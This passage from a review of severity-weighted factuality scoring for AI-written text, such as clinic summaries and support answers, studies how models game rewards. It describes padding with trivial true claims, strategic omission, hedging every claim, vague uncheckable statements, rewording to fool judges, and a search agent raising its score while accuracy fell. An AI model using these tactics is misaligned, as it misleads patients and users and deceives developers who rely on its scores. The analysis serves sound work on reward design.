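This would remove most of draft D's padding, but the weight measures how surprising a claim is, and the number of the patient's bus may be as hard to guess as the dose. True but irrelevant details could therefore still dilute the errors. Jiang and colleagues offer an optional relevance check for such details, but a severity score would also need its own weights for harm.

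Padding also raises scores on metrics that grade a summary as a whole. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that compare a summary with its source. Adding sentences with no content raised the scores on most of these metrics. For several, the increase was often larger than the gain from switching to a more accurate model.

Another test added a random sentence from the source to inaccurate summaries. Scores from four of the six metrics rose too much, in many cases at least as much as when a person corrected the error. Scores from a fifth metric, QuestEval, didn't rise too much, but they didn't respond to the corrections either.

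GPT-4o-mini, prompted for a score, was the hardest to fool, but it tended to rely on its own knowledge. The researchers gave it documents altered to contradict well-known facts, along with pairs of summaries. In each pair, one summary matched the document, and the other was true in the real world but unsupported by the document. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher in 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the document was accurate. Newer judges may do better. In a clinic, the same tendency could lead a judge to mark an unusual but correctly recorded dose as an error.

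### Saying less

A score that penalizes omissions lightly or not at all rewards short texts. Wang and colleagues' all-or-nothing reward reduced coverage, and grading each answer as a whole made captions shorter in *ClaimDiff-RL*. The training reward in that paper also rose fastest in the runs whose captions shrank sharply, so a developer watching only the reward would have thought these runs were the most successful.

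A model can leave out a doubtful claim without gaming the score. If it can't determine the dose, omitting it is better than guessing. Omission becomes a problem when the model could have stated the dose correctly but the penalty leads it to leave the dose out.

### Hedging and vagueness

Some definitions of hallucination exempt hedged statements. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) counts a false statement as a hallucination only if the model presents it "without qualifying language". Under this definition, "the dose may be 50 mg" carries no penalty even if the dose is wrong.

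A severity score that gives hedged errors a lower level can be gamed in a similar but milder way. If a dose has a 10% chance of being wrong, stating it plainly has an expected penalty of 2.5 points, and adding "may" reduces this to 0.5. If hedging carries no penalty when the dose is right, the best strategy is to hedge every claim. The patient then can't tell which claims are really doubtful. *ClaimDiff-RL* names hedging and repetition as two common patterns of reward hacking in image captions.

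A vague claim can avoid the check completely. The procedure in *Stick to What You Know* leaves claims marked "not known" out of the count. *Baichuan-M3* counts uncertain claims as errors in training, but it first discards text with too little context to form a factual statement, which could include "Take your warfarin as directed." Jiang and colleagues showed with trained models that vague and obviously true claims raise precision. It is only an inference from the formula that uncheckable claims would spread in training.

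### Lighter classes and softer wording

When a score weights classes differently, a model can lower its penalty by switching to errors that carry less weight. KuaFu shifted slightly towards missed detections, but Hui and colleagues intended this, so it wasn't gaming.

The same weights also allow a less welcome way to lower the score, which is to replace one wrong answer with another that is penalized less. Suppose a user asks which shoes they bought last week, and the records show only a purchase from last year. Inventing a pair scores 0.45, but presenting last year's pair as last week's counts as a wrong date and scores 0.24.

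In a related experiment from *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms. The agent gained points for correct answers and for answers grounded in the search results, and lost points for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

At step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, and the grounding measure was about 88%. But on questions kept out of training, the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The agent was scoring easier points while giving up correct answers. Verma argues that changing the weights would only move the loophole, because the other terms add to the score whether or not the answer is correct. This was a single training run, and its score had no severity levels, but a severity score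 that adds up separate penalties has the same structure.

A model can also improve its score by keeping the error and changing the wording. In Ramprasad and Wallace's tests, two metrics often gave a sentence a lower score when it was rephrased with a negation, even though its meaning stayed the same. Chen and colleagues' model likewise exploited a judge's stylistic preferences. These results concern factuality and overall scores, but severity levels could be just as sensitive to wording. If draft A added that the pharmacist will confirm the dose, a judge might treat the overdose as less serious. Telling the judge to assume that nobody catches the error would remove that reason for leniency, but probably not all others.

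### How Baichuan-M3 tries to prevent padding and caution

*Baichuan-M3* contains the most detailed attempt to deal with padding and excessive caution together. Its starting point is the usual reward for reducing hallucinations:

reward = task reward − α × (hallucinated claims / all claims)

The task reward measures how well the answer meets a checklist, and α sets the strength of the penalty. According to the report, a model can add correct but unimportant statements to increase the number of claims, and a strict penalty can make it write short, cautious answers.

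The argument about padding rests on the formula alone, but the loss of quality from a strict penalty appeared in training. The team compared three versions of the reward. The scores come from HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions on a scale that the report gives here as a fraction of 1:

| Reward | HealthBench score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| No factuality penalty | About 0.68 | Rose to about 8% |
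| Fixed penalty | Fell severely | Fell to a similar level as with the full method |
| Full method | About 0.665 | Fell to about 3.5% |

The full method changes both how claims count and when the penalty applies, so the comparison can't show which change preserved answer quality.

The method groups similar claims by comparing lists of numbers that represent their meanings. This stops a model from gaming the score by stating one safe fact in ten ways, but it doesn't help with draft D, whose 20 trivial claims are all different.

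Saliency weights are supposed to deal with those. The weight of a claim is its highest similarity to any sentence in the response:

weight = largest value of similarity(claim, sentence)

The weight measures only how closely a claim resembles the response's own sentences, not clinical harm, though the report describes it as a way to concentrate penalties on core errors. If a summary says "The clinic has a waiting room", the extracted claim repeats the whole sentence and gets a weight close to 1. A warfarin dose in a long sentence that also covers diet and the next appointment would probably get a lower weight.

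The earlier assumption that draft D's trivial claims would get a weight of 0.1 is therefore optimistic. If all the weights are close to 1, the padding works as well as it does against a plain count. A model could also reduce the penalty for a doubtful claim by placing it in a long sentence. Both points follow from the formula, but the report doesn't test them.

### A penalty that switches on

*Baichuan-M3* phases in its factuality penalty with these formulas:

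total reward = task reward − λ × (weighted share of false or uncertain claims)

λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (task reward − 0.85)))

The model has a small incentive to give worse answers because the penalty grows as the task reward rises. Suppose 10% of the claims in an answer, by weight, are false or uncertain. With a task reward of 0.82, λ is 0.18 and the total is 0.802. Raising the task reward to 0.88 increases λ to 0.82, and the total falls to 0.798.

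The problem occurs only when more than 8% of claims are bad and the switch is near its middle. Without the factuality training, refuted and uncertain claims made up 8.3% of all claims on HealthBench-Hallu, so some individual answers were probably above 8%. The difference in reward is small, and it matters less as the error rate falls. The problem would be much bigger if the same switch were used with a severity weight of 25, because the penalty would grow far faster than the task reward.

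### How much of the improvement is real

The factuality training reduced refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% of all claims, while the HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. The results don't include the number of claims per answer, so padding could account for some of the reduction. But it seems unlikely to account for all of it, because the trained model would have had to make about 1.9 times as many claims with the same number refuted.

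The evaluation used the same type of checker as the training, so the model may have learned to exploit some of the checker's mistakes. But the evaluation was also stricter. In training, a small model extracted the claims and found only 73% of those that GPT-5 found, so the rest could not be penalized. In the evaluation, GPT-5 extracted the claims, and every claim was checked with new searches. Refuted claims still fell by almost half, so the improvement probably isn't limited to claims the small model could find.

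The team also compared the model's false claims with its apparent internal knowledge. After training, 44.9% of the refuted claims matched that knowledge, a higher share than before. This suggests that the model became less likely to contradict its internal knowledge, which is an improvement. The report calls the remaining errors "predominantly" honest ones, although fewer than half of them matched the model's internal knowledge.

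These figures don't show whether dangerous errors fell as much as harmless ones. Neither the training reward nor the main results include severity levels, and the report lists rare high-risk errors as an open problem.

### Adding coverage to the score

The obvious way to stop a model from improving its score by saying less is to reward coverage or penalize omissions. This resembles one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, in which the machine has to leave the attributes outside its objective unchanged. They acknowledge that this is hard when designers don't know all the attributes. A checklist for a clinic summary gives the model a reason to include the dose and the next appointment if they are listed, but no reason to mention an unusual allergy that nobody thought to add.

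Rewards for completeness can also cause padding. When the Baichuan team trained a model to interview patients with a single reward for the whole consultation, the model's checklist score rose steadily, but it asked more redundant questions. A penalty for repetition across the whole consultation reduced the redundancy but sharply lowered the score for logical order. Penalizing only the exchange that contained the repetition gave better results for both redundancy and logical order. This result supports attaching each penalty in a summary to the faulty sentence, where the training method allows it.

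### Making hedges cost something

*ClaimDiff-RL* uses two defences against hedging. The judge counts a hedge as an error if the image clearly settles the question, and a separate formula lowers the reward for ambiguous phrases:

reward × e^(−c × (ambiguous phrases − allowance))

The reduction applies only to hedging phrases above the allowance, which depends on the caption's length. If c were 0.1, three phrases over the allowance would reduce the reward by 26%. The formula counts only hedges that its detection pattern recognizes, such as "possibly" or "might be", and it can't distinguish honest doubt from evasion. If longer captions get a larger allowance, padding a caption would also allow more hedges.

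Another approach is to give less credit for a correct claim when the model hedges it. If a hedge saves s points on a wrong claim and costs c points on a correct one, hedging pays only when the probability that the claim is right is below

s / (s + c)

With the weights of the running example, a hedge that lowers an overdose from critical to major reduces the penalty by 20 points. If hedging a correct dose loses half a point, hedging raises the expected score whenever the dose is less than 97.6% likely to be correct. Lowering that threshold to 90% would require a loss of about 2.2 points, more than the single point a correct claim earns, so the reward for a correct dose would also have to increase. This method depends on the model estimating its own accuracy realistically, but it still lets the model hedge when it is unsure.

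### Changing the rubrics

A model trained against a fixed checklist can, over time, learn to exploit the checklist's weaknesses. The Baichuan team saw long-winded answers, defensive stock phrases and invented details when it used fixed checklists in an earlier version. *Baichuan-M3* keeps a core checklist for each question and adds criteria based on the model's own answers. An AI agent looks for high-scoring answers with hidden faults and drafts new criteria, which human experts review. A criterion is added only if the model often violates it, and is removed once violations have almost stopped.

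Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory supports updating the objective regularly. If people keep switching it to the attributes that currently matter most to them, each step can improve their welfare. The guarantee requires that the machine change the world slowly relative to the updates and not waste resources. A training run between two rubric reviews may not meet the first condition.

Rubrics that change over time have other weaknesses. They cover only faults that the agent and the experts notice, and a fault may return after its criterion is removed. Scores from different months are also no longer comparable, so a developer needs a fixed test to see whether the model is improving. The report gives no separate results for changing the rubrics.

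### Keeping a judge out of training

A judge that isn't used to compute the reward can reveal gaming that doesn't show up in the training score. Verma noticed the falling accuracy only because of the questions kept out of training.

A second judge helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If each judge overlooks 20% of wrong doses, both overlook only 4% when their mistakes are independent, but the full 20% when they miss the same ones. Models that rely on the same medical knowledge may well fail on the same unusual prescriptions. The second judge also helps less if the developer keeps choosing the model version that it scores best, because it then becomes part of the optimization. People who check a random sample of texts are slower, but they are less likely to miss the same errors as a model.

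### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls, a developer can stop optimizing near the peak. Finding the peak requires some measure of true quality, since the proxy score doesn't show where it is. For clinic summaries, that measure would have to include missed doses and critical errors, which tests of general ability like the ones Chen and colleagues used wouldn't detect.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing drift from the original model had the same effect as stopping training earlier. It didn't improve the true score at a given amount of drift, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Aouad and colleagues propose that the amount of drift allowed should rise with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to build the proxy. This rule doesn't apply to a judge that a developer sets up with written instructions and no comparison data.

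Early stopping also works only if the score improves the text to begin with, which a score that ignores omissions may not do.

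## Whether the score measures factual quality

A test is valid if it measures what its designers intend it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which examines tests for language models, takes the idea from psychology, where researchers test things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Factual quality is similar, because nobody can read it off a clinic summary as they would read a temperature off a thermometer. For a severity score, validity involves four separate questions:

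- Does the score agree with the judgment of experts?
- Does it cover everything that matters, including omissions? (This is called content validity.)
- Does a better score predict better results in use, such as fewer patients who take a wrong dose? *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) calls agreement with an outside result of this kind criterion validity.
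- Do the answers stay the same after a developer has trained a model on the score?

A score can identify errors accurately and still fail to reflect how serious they are. A checker might agree with doctors about every claim in the four clinic summaries, but if it reported only the plain error rate, draft A, which contains the overdose, would still rank above draft B, which contains the wrong bus.

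A method can also give consistent results that are often wrong, so consistency doesn't establish validity. *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for checking long texts, ran its verification step three times on the same sentences. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each type of claim, was 71.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

### FActScore and its successors

Many current scores are based on FActScore, which appeared in 2023. It splits a text into atomic facts, the smallest statements that make sense by themselves, and calculates

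precision = supported claims / all claims

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes how two later methods changed this procedure. SAFE works on topics other than biographies, rewrites vague claims so that a search can check them, and drops irrelevant claims. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could confirm, and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret them. Its developers left out the relevance check because they thought it removed too many checkable claims.

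Precision alone favors short texts, so researchers often combine it with a measure of recall. If S is the number of supported claims and K is a target number, recall is S/K, up to a maximum of 1. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With a target of 10 claims, the clinic summaries would score as follows:

| Draft | Supported claims | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
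|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (overdose) | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B (three minor errors) | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C (no dose) | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| D (overdose and padding) | 29 of 30 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The two drafts with the overdose rank highest. Recall in this formula counts true claims of any kind, so it doesn't measure coverage of the facts a patient needs. FActScore and its successors may be good enough for comparing how accurately models write about well-known people, but they lack content validity for clinic summaries even when every verdict is correct.

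The score also depends on K, the target number of claims. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing. Amatya and colleagues found that changing which models were in the comparison could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers.

### Four steps that can fail

Draft A receives its 25 penalty points only if the software extracts the claim about the dose, finds the evidence that the dose is 5 mg, judges the claim false and labels the error critical. If each step worked 90% of the time and failures were independent, the full penalty would apply in about 66% of cases.

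**Extracting the claims.** *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites a comparison in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 32.9, depending on the extraction method. "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986" can be one claim or three (the medal, the event and the year). Schmidt and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, treat the definition of an atomic fact as an open question. Weighted error density depends on the claim count, so 25 penalty points give a density of 1.24 with 20.2 claims and 0.76 with 32.9.

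Even the same method can give different lists of claims. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical claims from fewer than half of them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) checked the claims its software had extracted from 100 of Google's AI-written search summaries. Fifteen summaries had a wrongly extracted claim, and more than 15 had a missing fact. Missing facts are worse for a severity score, because an error that isn't extracted carries no penalty.

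VeriScore's result depends on the evidence it searches, because it gives a true claim the same label as a false one when the search results don't support it. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed. The Wikipedia passages supported two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported.

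A clinic summary has a clearer source, the transcript of the visit, but someone still has to decide what the transcript supports. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a report by Augnito Research, tested two sets of judging instructions on notes from 100 consultations. A strict judge flagged everything the transcript didn't explicitly state and found an average hallucination rate of 35.2%. A second judge accepted paraphrases, standard clinical phrases and reasonable medical inferences, and could look up terms in a medical knowledge base. It found a rate of 9.1%, close to the human annotators' 10.4%.

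Many of the extra flags concerned ordinary medical reasoning. If a patient describes burning stomach pain after months of taking ibuprofen every day, a doctor may reasonably record a suspected ulcer even if nobody mentioned one. The more lenient judge still had to flag any dose with no equivalent in the transcript, so it should catch the 50 mg in draft A. However, similar averages don't show that the judge and the annotators flagged the same claims, because each could flag a tenth of a note without flagging any of the same claims.

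Amatya and colleagues had two team members label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their agreed labels on 84% of the claims (kappa 0.65). Where both people had independently given the same label, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. About a third of its penalties would therefore be undeserved. In a severity score, rejecting a correct dose could take 25 points off a good summary.

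A checker can also accept claims it should reject. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, both of the verifier's mistakes in the human check were of this kind. A developer therefore has to measure both false acceptances and false rejections, since their consequences are very different when some errors carry a weight of 25.

If the judge labels the overdose major instead of critical, draft A's penalty falls from 25 to 5, which is still worse than draft B's 3. If the judge labels it minor, draft A's penalty falls below draft B's. Human annotators agree less about severity than about whether a claim is correct, so there is no firm standard for checking the judge's severity labels.

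*GO FIGURE* (2020), an early framework for testing factuality metrics, requires a metric to worsen as a summary becomes less factual. A severity score should also worsen more when the added error is more dangerous. Developers could test this by planting errors of known severity in copies of a correct summary, for example changing the weekday in one copy and the dose in another.

Jing and colleagues ran a simpler test of this type on their scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 was the best judge overall, but it gave the lowest score to 6.8% of 1,393 correct sentences, mostly because it treated sentences that left out part of the source as false. The instructions also penalized adjectives with no basis in the source, although one of the tasks, describing holiday properties, allowed the model to add expressive ones. Better judges wouldn't solve this second problem, because the scale didn't fit the task.

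### How well judges agree with experts

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing it with experts, but experts also make mistakes. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims in AI-written research reports on their own fields. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the others, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four fifths of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have misjudged at least 24% of those.

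Accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI systems challenged labels and the specialists decided each dispute. People therefore seem better at reviewing a reasoned objection than at finding every error alone. But the final labels depend partly on which labels the AI systems challenged, so they are a less independent standard for testing AI judges.

Some disagreements are about how strictly to read a claim, not about the facts. In *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI-written news, experts judging whether claims were accurate agreed with an alpha of only 0.39. Most of their disagreements were of this kind, such as one about what "most states" say about the UN Security Council. In a similar example from Reiter, readers disagreed about whether a basketball team's "frontcourt" had done most of the damage because some thought the word meant two players and others three. An AI judge can't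 closely match experts who disagree with each other about such claims.

Agreement is much better on some tasks. *ClinHallu* (2026) looks for hallucinations at three stages of a medical model's reasoning. Kappa was 0.79 to 0.83 between its AI judge and human evaluators, nearly as high as between two humans (0.82 to 0.86).

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges in medicine. Thirteen of them reported simple rates of agreement with experts, which ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Agreement was higher on well-defined tasks, such as checking facts in accounts of hospital stays (89%), than on more subjective ones, such as rating mental health counselling (73%). In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but its agreement fell to 51% under a different standard.

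Simple agreement rates also make a judge look good when errors are rare. Asgari and colleagues' clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in GPT-4's notes. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with them on 98.5% of the sentences and missed every major error. A developer needs to know what share of the major errors a judge finds, and measuring that requires a test set that contains enough major errors.

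An AI judge that agrees with human raters on one criterion also may not agree with them on another. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of medical second opinions, cites a comparison of five AI judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some criteria, and combining several judges helped only a little. *AI Consilium* recommends checking an AI judge against physicians separately for each criterion. A severity score would need at least two such checks, one for whether a claim is wrong and one for how severe the error is.

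An average can also hide poor results on subtle errors. Ramprasad and Wallace trained a simple classifier to predict human verdicts on summaries from surface features, such as how many words a summary shares with its source. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confident and right, and hard if it was confident and wrong. All six metrics they tested did worse on the hard summaries. Some of those may be hard because the human label was wrong, but the result is still a reason for caution with medical notes, because a summary with a tenfold overdose can differ from the correct one by a single zero.

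### True claims that mislead together

Checking claims one at a time can miss falsehoods that arise from how the claims fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test of this weakness. They split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events within each summary, and had GPT-4o-mini write a smooth new summary in the shuffled order. In one example, a woman leaves a man because he is violent. In the reordered version, her outing with another man seems to have provoked the violence.

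Zheng and colleagues measured how often each method scored a correct summary above a reordered one, where guessing gives 50%. The rate was 50.5% for FActScore and 56.6% for AlignScore, which checks whole sentences. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 64.2%, when it read the whole text. Newer models would probably do better at reading whole texts, but a newer model inside FActScore would help much less, because a list of separate facts contains no information about their order. Zheng and colleagues' own method, which also checks the sequence of events, beat the existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%.

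Order can matter just as much in a medical note. "The patient developed a rash and started penicillin" contains the same two facts as "The patient started penicillin and developed a rash", but the second suggests an allergy.

Leaving something out can have a similar effect. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which studies discussions between AI models, found that losing caveats, conditions or counterevidence could make the remaining facts misleading. For example, "stop taking warfarin before the operation" is dangerous advice if it omits the doctor's condition, "but only if the surgeon confirms it". Claims can also contradict each other. Reiter mentions a summary that reports both "no family history of bowel issues" and a father with colon cancer, so one of the two must be false, even if nobody knows which.

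*EAVer* (2026) groups related claims before checking them, mainly to avoid repeated searches. A judge scoring severity could use the same grouping to also identify what a reader who knew only the summary would wrongly believe from the text as a whole. The judge could give that false belief a severity level like any other error.

### What is left after training

A score may agree with experts on ordinary texts but not on texts from a model trained to raise that score. Amatya and colleagues used five methods to train the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to be more factual, and scored the results with the same tools. Almost none of the trained models did significantly better than the original on any test.

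One of the two exceptions was FAITH, a method that trains models on short answers. Its biographies had the highest precision, but they contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 before training. The other was the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which raised F1@K on biographies by 0.017 once irrelevant claims no longer counted.

Scores for short answers had a similar problem. The published version of another model, KnowRL, declined to answer most questions on a test of obscure facts. Its reported score excludes refusals, so declining more questions automatically raised the score.

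Amatya and colleagues also argue that the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* encourages true but irrelevant claims, because answers with more of these claims received higher rewards. They found such claims in 36% of that model's biographies. But the figure ranged from 36% to 46% across all the methods that wrote long answers, so this reward doesn't seem to have made the problem worse than the other methods did.

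The study is better evidence about the scores than about the training methods. Each model had only one training run, often much shorter than the original developers' run, so longer training might have produced larger gains. Changing the evidence source or the judge affected the scores more than changing the training method. A developer who sees a gain of two or three points should therefore check that it also appears with a different judge.

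### A weighted reward for customer support

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* covers a reward with severity weights from training to live use. The company T-Tech trained an AI agent to answer questions about a referral program, in which customers earn a bonus for inviting friends. The agent looks up the customer's records and the program's rules. It can then answer, ask a question, pass the customer to a human operator or return the conversation to general support.

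The team started with past replies by human operators, but these weren't fully reliable as models to imitate. Of 8,680 factual claims in the replies, only 74.8% had full support in the records and rules available to the agent. The team used only the supported claims as targets for coverage. It then trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, with GRPO on 4,270 conversations. The reward for a written answer was

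reward = min(1, p × (0.3 + 0.7c) + r) × (0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − v)) × t

- p is precision, which measures how well the evidence the agent looked up supports its claims.
- c is coverage of the operator's supported claims, normally capped at how fully the answer addresses what the customer wanted.
- r is a bonus of up to 0.2 for looking up the relevant rules.
- v is the severity of any violations, from 0 to 1.
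- t reduces the reward for very long or badly formed output.

The severity term usually adds up the weights of the checks that an answer fails:

v = min(1, total weight of failed checks + 0.15 × how far the answer misses the customer's need)

Expert support-quality assessors commented on 674 of the agent's answers, and the team turned their recurring complaints into 14 yes-or-no checks. It kept the ten that an earlier version of the agent failed in more than 5% of conversations and clearly more often than human operators did. These ten cover faults such as skipping a required look-up, explaining a delayed bonus misleadingly or revealing information that the customer shouldn't see.

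The team set each check's weight by hand, between 0.1 and 0.5. Breaking a mandatory rule or disclosing restricted information got 0.5. The weights took into account reviewers' opinions of answers with each fault, how common the fault was, and how consistently it appeared. A fault weighted 0.5 therefore isn't necessarily five times as harmful as one weighted 0.1.

Suppose an answer has a precision of 0.9 and a coverage of 0.8, with no bonus or other deductions. It scores 0.77 if it passes every check, 0.54 if it fails one with a weight of 0.5, and 0.31 if it fails two such checks. A third failure does not lower the score further, because v has reached its maximum.

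The 5% rule for choosing checks would be dangerous in a clinic because it drops any fault that occurs in only 1% of conversations, however harmful. A well-functioning scribe should make tenfold dosing errors less often than that, so the rule would drop them too. The reward is also only partly a severity score, because a false claim lowers p, which has no severity weights.

### What the weighted checks changed

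Before adding the ten checks, the team used a single overall score for how well an answer followed the rules. The team compared the two versions on 500 past conversations, using GPT-5.5 to measure the share of written answers that made an unsupported claim, distorted the evidence or broke a rule. GPT-5.5 also judged whether each response addressed the customer's need.

| Penalty for violations | Flagged answers | Need addressed | Conversations answered in writing |
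|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rule score | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Ten weighted checks | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |
| Ten weighted checks, plus length and format penalties (final version) | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Flagged answers fell from 9.6% to 7.2% of all conversations even though the agent answered more customers, so the improvement didn't come from answering less.

It is much less clear that the weights caused the improvement, because the new version also introduced specific checks and a penalty for missing the customer's need. The team never tried the same ten checks with equal weights, so naming the faults alone might have worked just as well.

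The test also overlaps with the reward, because GPT-5.5 supplied the judgments for both and the test counts rule violations that the reward directly penalizes. This overlap can affect the results. In an earlier experiment, adding the overall rule score to a reward with no penalty for violations cut flagged answers from 26.7% to 17.2%, while the share of responses that addressed the customer's need fell slightly.

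To check whether the result depended on using GPT-5.5 as the judge, the team had three other models judge the final agent and a version trained with supervised fine-tuning on example answers from GPT-5.5. All four judges rated the final agent higher, but the error rates varied by judge. GPT-5.5 flagged 13.6% of the supervised model's answers and 8.6% of the final agent's, while Kimi K3 flagged 4.5% and 1.5%. The final agent's ranking above the supervised model is therefore more trustworthy than either model's error rate.

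### The judge and the human reviewers

The team also compared the GPT-5.5 judge with human reviewers on 1,025 answers held out from the judge's development. An answer counted as wrong if at least one reviewer found an error. The judge flagged 74% of the wrong answers, and 83% of its flags were correct by this standard. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.378.

The team then examined all 291 disagreements:

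| Reason for the disagreement | Answers |
|---|---|
| The judge missed a substantive error | 103 |
| The reviewers saw currency symbols that their software had corrupted | 70 |
| The judge flagged an unsupported addition that the reviewers considered harmless | 67 |
| The reviewers missed an omission that the judge had found | 40 |
| Other | 11 |

Correcting the labels for the corrupted symbols and the missed omissions raised kappa to 0.619. This is a fairer estimate of the judge's ability, but it is probably too high because the team looked for mistakes mainly where the judge and the reviewers disagreed. They didn't report a similar review of answers that both had passed, so errors that both missed would still count as agreement.

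The 67 harmless additions show why a severity level is useful. The judge was right that the claims were unsupported, even though they did no damage, as the reviewers correctly noted. With a yes-or-no label, the judge and reviewers disagree, whereas a severity score could record a minor error.

The reported figures also imply that about 69% of the 1,025 answers had a flag from at least one reviewer. The judge flags fewer than 9% of the final agent's answers, so the comparison provides little evidence about the judge's accuracy when errors are rare.

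### Results with real customers

T-Tech ran two live trials. The first lasted nine days, involved 19,118 customers and compared several versions of the agent with the company's old rule-based bot. Assessors who didn't know which system had written an answer reviewed 800 conversations for each trained model. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors chose the same category.

Critical errors appeared in 0.9% of the final agent's conversations (95% confidence interval 0.4% to 1.8%) and 3.1% of the supervised model's (2.1% to 4.6%), and the intervals don't overlap. Unsupported claims, critical or not, appeared in 0.6% of the final agent's answers and 5.0% of the supervised model's. The judge's preference for the final agent therefore held up with independent human reviewers and real customers, which is stronger evidence of validity than agreement on a fixed test set.

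In the second trial, which lasted eight days, the final agent handled 17,745 conversations and the old bot 17,552. The share that closed without a human operator, which T-Tech calls automation, was 80.8% for the agent and 63.3% for the bot. A conversation may also close because the customer gives up, without the problem being solved. But the agent's customers were also less likely to contact the company again within 48 hours (28.9% against 34.1%), which suggests that the agent solved more problems. Customer satisfaction was slightly lower with the agent (4.38 against 4.45), but the difference could be due to chance.

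These results support the system as a whole, not the severity weights in particular. The agent differed from the old bot in its model, tools and written rules, and from the supervised model in its entire training method. No live trial compared weighted checks with unweighted ones.

The first trial also included an agent whose reward favored answers that resembled the operators' style. For each common situation, the team wrote a template with the right content, order and tone, and a judge compared answers with the template. The judge agreed reasonably well with people about which of two answers was better (kappa 0.63 on 1,500 pairs). Excluding ties, it chose the style-trained agent's answers over the final agent's in 74.2% of comparisons.

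| Model | Flagged answers (offline) | Need addressed (offline) | Critical errors (live) | Automation (live) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 13.6% | 80.4% | 3.1% | 82.2% |
| Trained for style | 23.5% | 72.4% | 2.8% | 78.6% |
| Final | 8.6% | 71.5% | 0.9% | 84.4% |

With real customers, the style-trained agent closed fewer conversations without help and made about three times as many critical errors. The style judge measured something that people recognized but didn't predict which agent would be more useful. The measure of whether a response addressed the customer's need didn't predict this either, since the final agent had the lowest score on it and the highest automation.

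The share of flagged answers ranked the three models correctly for automation. It was less accurate for critical errors, because the style-trained agent had far more flagged answers than the supervised model but a similar rate of critical errors. One likely reason is that the share counts harmless and dangerous errors equally. With only three models, the correct order for automation could also be a coincidence, so T-Tech still needed the live trial to choose between them.
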